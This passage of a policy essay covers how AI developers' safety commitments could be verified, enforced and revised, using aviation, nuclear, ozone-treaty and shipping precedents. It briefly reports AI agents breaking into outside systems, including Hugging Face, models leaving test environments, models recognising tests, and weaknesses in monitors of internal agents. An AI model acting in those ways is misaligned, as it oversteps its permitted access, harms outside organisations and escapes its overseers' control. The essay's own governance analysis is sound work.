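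| E. No harm needed | Death or injury | A near miss can reveal the same flaw |
| F. Details go to rivals | Government only | Other developers have to fix their own models |
| G. Protected report | No protection | Staff will write more openly |

The scientist would probably object to D, because failed attempts are also informative. Suppose six developers each run a million agent tasks a day, and one task in a million ends in an unauthorised entry. The Office would receive 2,190 reports a year, which about ten analysts could handle if each took one report per working day. If failed attempts were 100 times as common, reporting them too would add 219,000 reports a year. Developers could instead send a quarterly count of failed attempts with a few examples.

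A company's lawyer would object to B because a junior engineer's suspicion could trigger the reporting deadline, and would ask to replace "good reason to believe" with "confirmed". A company could then postpone its report by investigating slowly. The drafters could compromise by accepting a two-sentence first report and allowing 30 days for the full account. The companies' competition lawyers would also prefer sending the details through the Office to exchanging them privately with rivals.

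G is the hardest choice. Victims of an attack would lose a useful document, and their lawyer would say the protection unfairly favors the industry. But the clause protects only the report, so victims could still obtain the underlying records and question the engineers in court. Without that protection, a developer's lawyers would edit every report before releasing it, and engineers at other companies would learn less from it.

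## Checking compliance and attaching consequences

A developer that has to report a break-in by its model within 72 hours will do so only if it notices the break-in and is willing to admit it. Rivals cannot easily check either, because the logs and the engineers are inside the company. They also need to find out quickly, since cheating pays better the longer it goes undetected. They have four main sources of information:

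| Source | What it covers | Who sees it | What a company can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What the company chooses to describe | Anyone, if the company publishes it | Doubts, weak evidence, tests it never ran |
| Outside audit | Models and documents that the company hands over | The auditor, then readers of the audit | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Embedded evaluator | Work in progress, internal data, conversations with staff | The evaluator; the public sees what the company does not redact | Whatever it refuses to show or removes before publication |
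| Incident report | One particular failure | Usually a government office | Failures it missed or defined away |

### What companies report about themselves

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is low. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on AI automating research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and its earlier research had shown that people judge such things poorly.

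In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but a rival reading it would have thought the company was further from the factor-of-2 threshold than it was.

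METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A self-report also depends on managers listening to bad news. On the day of the White House Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Employees may be the only people who know of such warnings, so California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

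### What an audit can miss

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. Such testing misses dangers from internal use, gives models a chance to recognise the test, and does not show whether the company's own procedures work, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

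Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened earlier in development. The argument serves Apollo's interests because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but an audit cannot prevent an attack that happens before the audit begins.

The terms of an audit matter as much as its timing. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. But even an unused veto weakens the evidence. If a company commissioned five reviews and vetoed the two least favorable, the public would see three fairly favorable ones and have no way of knowing about the others.

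Inspectors on a short visit can find faults without confirming that they are fixed. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use. METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

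### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team such access. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

Six METR employees have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use much the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can remove information that it judges to fall into categories it defined beforehand.

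METR's first large study under high access ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before the announcement. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed some fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

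METR's access had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. An agreement to slow capabilities work would depend on this check, so drafters should require it and not let companies cancel it.

METR concedes that Anthropic's redactions mean readers must rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". A second evaluator, bound by the same duty of secrecy, could check METR's reasoning. An arbiter employed by neither side could settle disputed redactions by deciding what counts as sensitive.

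METR took no payment for the study, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also admits that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. A rule that guaranteed access would remove that worry, and Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators.

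Accenture's position is harder because Anthropic will pay it to evaluate Anthropic. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

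No standard yet specifies what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts they would have much to verify, because companies rarely make safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

This objection is strong when an evaluator is asked to certify that a model is safe, but much weaker for checks such as whether the developer ran the agreed test before release, used the agreed settings and acted on the result. The first shared protocol should consist mainly of duties like these. Evaluators at different companies would also have to use the same methods, or their findings would be as hard to compare as the companies' loss curves.

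### What incident reports reveal

Incident reports go to an authority after something has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them from information sharing, in which companies continually warn one another about threats. The Forum would require reports only for clearly defined incidents and leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, so that minor reports do not overwhelm officials.

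Rivals would then hear of a near miss only if the company chose to tell them. The Forum says its first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, though it gives no examples. Its director has testified that fear of antitrust law kept members cautious. The Forum's members would have to file any compulsory reports, so they also have an interest in a narrow definition.

A company can report only the incidents it has noticed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. A developer that has disclosed none may be safer, or it may have looked less carefully. Suppose company A has 20 incidents and detects half of them, while company B has 40 and detects a tenth. A reports ten and B four, so B looks safer even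 though it had twice as many incidents.

Embedded evaluators could correct for this by staging harmless break-ins. If a company's monitors caught 15 of 20, officials could estimate that the monitors catch about three-quarters of similar incidents. The estimate would be rough, and the staged incidents would have to resemble real ones, but officials could compare companies more fairly this way than by counting reports.

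### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept the White House's 2023 voluntary AI commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

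OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. The average in the published version was 54 per cent, and Wang and colleagues describe large differences between companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 generally scored higher than those that signed later. The earlier group included most of the developers with the largest safety teams, so the difference does not show that signing early made a company more careful.

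Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company with good security may say little about it for fear of helping thieves, so the scores do not prove that the weights were easy to steal. But the other signatories couldn't tell a discreet company from a negligent one. A confidential inspection that published only a pass or a fail would have let them tell the difference without helping thieves.

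### Chemical plants and nuclear power stations

Other industries have longer experience with promises that carry no penalties. American chemical companies launched the Responsible Care program in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main trade association required its members to accept codes on pollution and safety. In the early years, no outsider verified that members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that ignored them.

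In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the toxic emissions that members' and non-members' factories had to report to the federal government between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each factory's size and type. Members' factories improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that, without sanctions, some companies joined for the reputation and left the effort to others.

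These studies did not assign companies to the programme at random, and they measured emissions, not accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the owner's plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI developers would be more likely to keep a promise to prevent failures that drive away customers than a promise to prevent harm to strangers.

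American nuclear operators had more success with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The institute keeps the grades from the public but discusses them at a meeting of the operators' chief executives, where those with badly run plants have to face their peers.

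Rees (1994) called his book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because the operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. Several other conditions made their pressure on one another effective:

- Every operator belonged, so no company could gain by staying outside.
- Most sold electricity in separate regions and lost no customers by helping a neighbour.
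- The industry's insurer took the grades into account, so a poor one cost money.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant.

The last condition was decisive at Peach Bottom, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The institute had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and the two most senior executives soon left.

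Frontier developers meet few of these conditions. They compete for the same customers, so they could hardly lend engineers to inspect one another, and no American regulator has clear authority to shut down an unsafe developer. They do share some of the fear, since a catastrophe caused by one company could bring harsh rules for all. They could copy the confidential grades and the meeting of chief executives fairly easily if independent inspectors gave the grades.

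### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on peer pressure with almost none of that support. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems.
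2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The second and fourth layers could have helped at OpenAI, where staff warnings apparently went no further than the executives who dismissed them. It is harder for executives to withhold such warnings from a board committee that hears directly from the internal team. But the four points do not give other signatories the right to see the reports the board receives, so Google could not use the Accord to learn whether Meta's auditor had found a serious fault.

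Duball reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, which auditors would have to do under the third layer. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows that laws may follow. At those meetings, they could agree that each auditor will publish a short summary in a common format, which would let signatories check on one another without exchanging trade secrets.

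### Fines under state and European law

Governments can already punish some breaches. In the United States, state attorneys general enforce the two main laws.

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
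| EU AI Act | From 2 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California can fine a large developer for failing to publish its framework, failing to follow it, failing to file a required report, or making false statements about the risks. An incident is not in itself a violation. Because developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, a company that promises more risks more fines, which is a reason to set common minimum promises.

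The American fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could gain $50 million by skipping a promised test and releasing its model early. A fine of $1 million would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out. The European maximum would be $600 million, which would make skipping the test unprofitable if the chance of paying the fine were more than about 8 per cent.

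The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine a company that refuses or supplies misleading information, so a dishonest self-report is risky in itself. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, which may deter a company more than a fine because the company would lose revenue for as long as the restriction lasted.

American states are relying more on disclosure than on punishment. In their Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents to decide whether larger fines are justified.

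### The Federal Trade Commission and the courts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads its customers about keeping a voluntary promise, because federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer advertises that it tests every model for dangerous abilities but secretly skips the tests, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deceptive, provided the claim would matter to a reasonable customer.

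The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that either company broke the law.

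This power has two weaknesses as a way to enforce safety promises. First, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind; it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Second, the law punishes a false promise more readily than a missing one, so a cautious lawyer will replace "we will test every model" with "we aim to test our models". A shared protocol can prevent this by setting the same wording for everyone.

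People who suffer harm can sue without waiting for an agency to act. After the Hugging Face attack, a law firm and the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that the attack broke California's law against computer intrusion and that its agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. Anthropic has warned investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims."

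Lawsuits can produce large awards and force companies to hand over internal documents. But they come after the harm, and after a near miss, nobody may have a loss to sue over. Signatories could make the protocol a contract, which would let them sue one another, though a contract with penalties for releasing a model would risk an antitrust suit.

### Procurement and expulsion

Governments can also apply pressure as customers. A ministry could refuse to buy from a developer that lacks a current audit, without creating a new offence or going to court. For a company that sells $400 million of services a year to public bodies, losing three months of those sales would cost $100 million, far more than the state fines. The threat is weaker once an agency depends on one company's model and cannot replace it quickly. Officials could also use their buying power for ends unrelated to safety, so the purchasing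 condition should specify which audit is required and who may carry it out.

Expelling a member from an industry body would embarrass the developer, but it would also end the body's inspections of the company that most needs them. The body could instead suspend the member's vote and continue the inspections. It should also keep warning the member about threats, since a flaw the member leaves unrepaired can hurt people outside the company.

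### Whether penalties discourage candour

Penalties give companies a reason to hide what they did. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear fines, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage. If warning another company could trigger a duty to report to a regulator, companies would limit what they share.

Suppose the law imposes a fine of $1 million for a breach and another $1 million for concealing it, and a hidden breach has a 20 per cent chance of coming to light. A company that confesses pays $1 million. One that conceals the breach pays $2 million if caught, or $400,000 on average, so it does better to stay silent. There are three ways to reverse this:

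- Officials could raise the total penalty for a concealed breach above $5 million.
- Embedded evaluators could raise the chance of discovery. At 60 per cent, concealment costs $1.2 million on average.
- The law could waive the fine for a breach that the company reports promptly.

Since 1976, pilots and other staff in American aviation have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

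A similar scheme for AI would send reports of near misses to an office separate from the one that imposes fines. This design fits the clause on incident reporting, which protects the report but not the underlying records. The waiver should not apply if the developer knew of the flaw beforehand and did nothing, or if the same failure recurs after the developer promised to fix it. Otherwise a developer could gain immunity for a known danger by reporting it each time.

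## How a living agreement is revised, step by step

Reports of near misses make models safer only if someone then changes the rules that failed. A living agreement specifies in advance what triggers a review of its rules, who gathers the evidence, who proposes changes and who decides on them, when a change becomes binding, and how long companies have to adjust.

Drafters have to fit this procedure to the speed of the technology. CSIS dates the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos to April 2026, and a second Anthropic model, Fable, was in use by 12 June, at most about ten weeks later. OpenAI moved at a similar pace, from GPT-5.6 in the summer to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Ten weeks between models is a rough estimate from two companies, but it is enough to identify procedures that are far too slow.

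### What starts a review

A fixed date is the hardest review trigger to avoid, and everyone can plan for it. But with annual reviews, a rule that fails at a random moment goes unexamined for six months on average, and each developer releases two or three major models in the meantime.

An incident starts a review sooner and provides real evidence, but only after something has gone wrong. An incident that got little publicity may also be ignored, while a minor one that made the news gets a full inquiry. A test result can give earlier warning. The agreement might require a review as soon as two models complete every exercise in the common test, because the test can no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. A test trigger works only for failures that the drafters foresaw.

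The last possible trigger is the release of a new model. If nine members each released a model every ten weeks and every release triggered a full review, there would be about 47 reviews a year, far more than a panel could handle. A release should therefore lead to a short check of whether the common tests still work, and to a full review only if they don't.

Under METR's example of a company framework, the company reviews the framework at least every 12 months. It also reviews the framework when it plans to change how it develops models in a way that could make the risk unacceptable, when its models' abilities or safeguards change materially, or after a serious incident or near miss. The incident may involve another company's similar model. In each review, the company checks whether the framework will be adequate for the next 12 months and whether the company has followed it. METR has revised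 the example itself twice, in August and November 2025, mainly to match the final EU code and then SB 53.

In METR's version, the company decides whether it has grounds for an early review. A common agreement should also let an outsider start one, since members may all find the old rule convenient. The European Union's AI Act has a similar mechanism. A scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which can lead the Commission to place a model under the strictest requirements.

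### Choices after the trigger

The later steps each involve a choice between two reasonable designs:

| Step | First option | Case for it | Second option | Case for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Members' own experts | They know the models best | A standing outside panel | It has no product to protect |
| Proposal | Members only | Proposals will be practical | Members or the panel | A change that no member likes still gets a hearing |
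| Decision | Unanimity | Nobody is bound against its will | Two-thirds majority | One member cannot block everyone |
| Start date | After a long notice period | Companies can prepare | At once for new models | The next release is already covered |
| Older models | Exempt | Retesting costs money | Retested by a later date | An old model can be just as dangerous |

The voting rule makes the largest difference. Suppose each of nine members independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a sensible change. The change would pass 39 per cent of the time if all nine had to agree, but 99 per cent of the time if six votes were enough. Real companies influence one another, so the gap would be smaller in practice. Still, unanimity is a poor rule for anything that has to change often, even among members who mostly agree.

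A panel must also exist before anyone needs it. If it takes two months to recruit scientists, check their conflicts of interest and arrange access to unreleased models, the next major release will be out before they start work.

### The Montreal Protocol: a vote for numbers, ratification for new duties

The treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer can be revised at two speeds. Since 1990, Article 6 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* has required countries to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years. They convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels report within a year of being convened.

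Based on these assessments, the countries can "adjust" how much of a listed chemical anyone may produce or consume, and by when. The *Montreal Protocol* requires six months' notice of a proposed adjustment. Countries must try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort, by a two-thirds majority. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies them, according to the treaty text quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

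An adjustment can be very small. In December 1995 the countries changed the formula that caps HCFCs, a group of substitute chemicals that also damage ozone, by replacing the words "three point one" with "two point eight" (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). The new figure took effect on 5 August 1996, eight months after the meeting, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The first adjustments, which the countries made in London in June 1990, took effect a little over eight months later, going by the dates in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Including the six months' notice, an adjustment takes about 14 months from proposal to effect.

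Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers the coolant gases called HFCs, took effect among its first members in 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022. According to the text published by the Government of Canada, the amendment also widened the fast route by letting countries adjust the official figures for how strongly certain gases warm the climate. Members of an AI protocol could likewise start with a short list of things they may change by vote and lengthen it as they come to trust the process.

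The invented clause on biological weapons required a trial with 200 graduates in each group and set the threshold at 10 percentage points. Members could change either number by vote, but extending the clause to radiological weapons would be an amendment, which each company would have to sign. Companies can join such an agreement more easily because their rivals cannot impose entirely new duties on them by vote. But changing a number can also amount to imposing a new duty, since lowering the threshold from 10 points to 1 might bring nearly every model under the clause. The agreement could prevent this by treating any change of more than half as an amendment.

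The countries also had to stop one bloc from outvoting another. At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the largest consumers great influence. The London Amendment, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this condition in 1990. The majority must now include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. An AI protocol with six closed developers and three open-weight ones could similarly require six votes, including at least two from the open-weight group. Otherwise, the closed developers could pass a rule on their own, even if it would hurt the open-weight developers most.

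### Shipping rules: silence counts as consent

Older conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, could be changed only after a large share of member states, often two-thirds, had formally accepted the change. The IMO says this led to long delays. A government that had no objection but never completed the paperwork delayed a change as much as one that opposed it.

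Amendments to the IMO's own founding convention still need formal acceptance, which can take many years. One that the IMO's assembly adopted in November 1991 took effect in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*. Another, described in i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17 and 19 of the IMO Convention*, took nine years.

The 1974 convention on safety at sea, known as SOLAS, therefore reversed the default for its technical rules. Under the text reproduced by the legal publisher i-law, an amendment counts as accepted after two years unless more than a third of states object, or the objecting states have at least half of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. A two-thirds vote can shorten this period to as little as one year. The amendment then takes effect six months later, except for states that objected. Changes to the convention's basic articles still require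 formal acceptance, so SOLAS, like the Montreal Protocol, keeps a slower route for fundamental changes.

This method, called tacit acceptance, is much faster than the old one but still takes a while. According to the dates i-law lists, amendments adopted in May 2018 took effect about 20 months later, and some adopted in May 2016 took about 44 months. The longer delay let shipyards redesign once instead of four times, because four sets of amendments from those two years all took effect on 1 January 2020.

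For an AI protocol, the main advantage is that members who don't reply no longer count as opponents. Suppose five of nine members support a new test, one objects and three don't reply. The change fails if it needs six votes, but passes if blocking it takes more than three objections. One drawback is that a company could be bound by a rule its board never discussed. To avoid that, the secretariat could send each proposal to a named executive and start the objection period only when that person confirms receipt.

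Two features of the shipping system would work badly for AI. Letting objectors stay outside a change would exempt the developer that least wants to be careful. A test based on size, with computing power in place of tonnage, could let two very large companies block any change.

### The Clean Air Act: a five-year deadline that often slips

The Clean Air Act's five-year reviews are the best-known American attempt at planned adaptation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must base its air quality limits only on health and public welfare, not on the cost of tightening them, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) Review* (2025).

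In April 2026, reviews for five of the six pollutants were overdue. The dates of the last reviews below come from Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's survey of the standards:

| Pollutant | Last review | Next review due | Years overdue in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | 2016 | About 10 |
| Lead | 2016 | 2021 | About 5 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | 2023 | About 3 |
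| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | 2024 | About 2 |
| Ozone | 2020 | 2025 | Less than 1 |
| Fine particles | 2024 | 2029 | Not yet due |

Lawsuits have usually forced the EPA to finish its late reviews. Common Dreams (2011) published an announcement from campaigners and states suing over the review of fine particles, and the EPA set a new limit the following year. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Issues in the 114th Congress* (2015) reports that the agency was under a court order to finish its ozone review by 1 October 2015.

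Going to court does not make the process quick. The EPA began reviewing its air pollution standards for protecting plants and ecosystems in 2013, according to the Center for Environmental Health's *Lawsuit aims to speed EPA review of air pollution standards*. The Center for Biological Diversity (2022) and another group sued over the standards in 2022. The EPA issued its proposal in April 2024, 11 years after the work began (EPA, 2025).

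According to Jenner & Block, by April 2026 nobody was still suing to compel any of the overdue reviews, because environmental groups feared that the current administration would use a review to reach a result they disliked. A deadline enforced by lawsuits therefore works only while someone who can sue wants the review to happen.

Finishing a review on time does not make it a good one. *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) reports that in 2018 the EPA announced that it would speed up its reviews, and at the same time disbanded a panel of specialists who had traditionally advised its staff. In E&E News' *Pruitt goal for reg reviews a bridge too far for EPA*, John Bachmann, a former senior EPA official, questioned whether the aim was to finish before President Trump's term ended. The EPA kept its limit for fine particles in 2020, lowered it in 2024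 under the next president, and is now asking a court to strike down the 2024 decision.

Some legislators want less frequent reviews. The *Air Quality Standards Implementation Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, proposed ten years between reviews instead of five. This has some merit, since a new limit sets off years of further work. The EPA decides which areas meet the limit, states write plans for those that don't, and the agency writes a federal plan where necessary. Even the first step can run late. Campaigners sued the EPA in April 2026 for missing a two-year deadline to decide which areas met the 2024 limit.

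An AI protocol could borrow the federal plan, which stops a state from avoiding a new limit by failing to write its own plan. A developer that had no approved plan by the due date for meeting a revised standard would have to follow a ready-made one.

The protocol would also need a better way than lawsuits to enforce its review dates. If members had not voted by the deadline, the panel's recommended number could take effect until they did. Members who disliked the recommendation would then have the strongest reason to hold the vote on time. Because this rule would give the panel real power, it should apply only to numbers that members can already change by vote.

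### What SB 53's review clauses have produced

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to review its safety framework at least once a year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also has a separate review clause for the state.

Nobody has to approve the change, and a month is a long time when major models arrive every ten weeks. A developer could relax a safeguard, release a model under the new wording and explain the change three weeks later. It can be fined for breaking its framework, but it can legally rewrite the framework first. Members of a shared protocol should publish the change and the reasons for it before the new wording takes effect.

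The state's clause requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine the law's coverage: those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. As an example of what the current threshold can miss, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited DeepSeek's latest models, which fell below it although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones.

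The department has not yet recommended anything, and its first report is not due until 1 January 2027. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, gives the due date and lists no report so far.

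The comment period closed before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and before Anthropic's Sam McCandlish revealed in December that most of the company's 2026 models had used less computing power than the threshold. The department can still take both into account, because the law directs it to assess recent evidence itself. But it is also directed to prefer definitions that let a company know before training whether it will be covered. That favours compute over capability scores, because a company can plan how much compute it will use but learns a model's score only after training.

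The review also leaves out the definition of a "critical safety incident", so even if the department recommends a perfect threshold, developers might still not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

However good the recommendations are, only the legislature can change the law. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required a state agency to update its definition of a covered model every year by regulation, according to the California Legislature's summary. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that SB 53 "lacks updateability". It notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. Congress passes far fewer, so a federal law that relied on recommendations would probably become outdated faster.

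### What the European procedures have produced

European rules can change in four ways, which have moved at very different speeds. First, companies can revise their own frameworks. Under METR's example, which follows the EU code, a developer reviews its framework every year and repeats the full risk assessment of its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. The developer also sends the European AI Office an unredacted copy of any new framework within five business days, so officials learn of a change sooner than they would under California's 30-day rule.

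The second is the European Commission's power to change the compute threshold without a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. This procedure works much like tacit acceptance in shipping but is several times faster.

So far the Commission has not used this power to move the threshold from 10²⁵ operations. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that governments and experts had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Dozens of models were expected to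 pass the threshold within months.

The third route, amending the AI Act itself, should be the slowest. Yet the Council of the EU's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the Commission proposed a package of amendments in November 2025 and Parliament voted on it on 16 June 2026. Legislators had a strong reason to hurry because important duties were due to apply that August. The threshold had no such deadline, and even a fast procedure for changing it is of little use if nobody has to start it.

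The fourth route is to interpret the existing text. The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of its codes of practice but sets no interval for them, and the Commission's internal note gave codes of practice low priority for 2026. Guidance has appeared instead. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains the commitment requiring companies to say who is responsible for managing severe risks. It includes a detailed checklist and separates four roles: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance. Such guidance is quick and needs no vote, but it can only clarify duties that the code already contains.

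The EU's process for gathering evidence is working, but the Commission has no date by which it must act on the findings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office presented a survey of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum on 16 November. The chair and vice-chair of the scientific panel also took part in the meeting.

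### Emergency rules

Even a fast procedure leaves a gap between the discovery of a danger and the vote. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law, would cover that gap by letting named senior officials issue emergency orders that immediately halt a model's development or use. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would also lapse if the court failed to rule within a fixed period. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

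Three days is a sensible limit for an order that can shut down a company's main product. A private protocol has no court to grant extensions, and its members would run a serious antitrust risk if they agreed to stop one another's releases. Its emergency rules should therefore be less restrictive but last longer. For instance, they could require extra tests and monitoring for 90 days without controlling when anyone may release a model.

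### A revision from start to finish

In this invented example, nine developers share a protocol that includes a cyberattack test. The test has ten exercises in which a model tries to break into a simulated company network. The protocol requires strong safeguards for models that complete eight or more. In March 2027 a new model easily completes all ten, so the test can no longer measure how dangerous that model or its successors are.

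| Date in 2027 | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | A member's unreleased model completes all ten exercises |
| 4 March | 3 | The evaluator embedded at that company notifies the protocol's secretariat |
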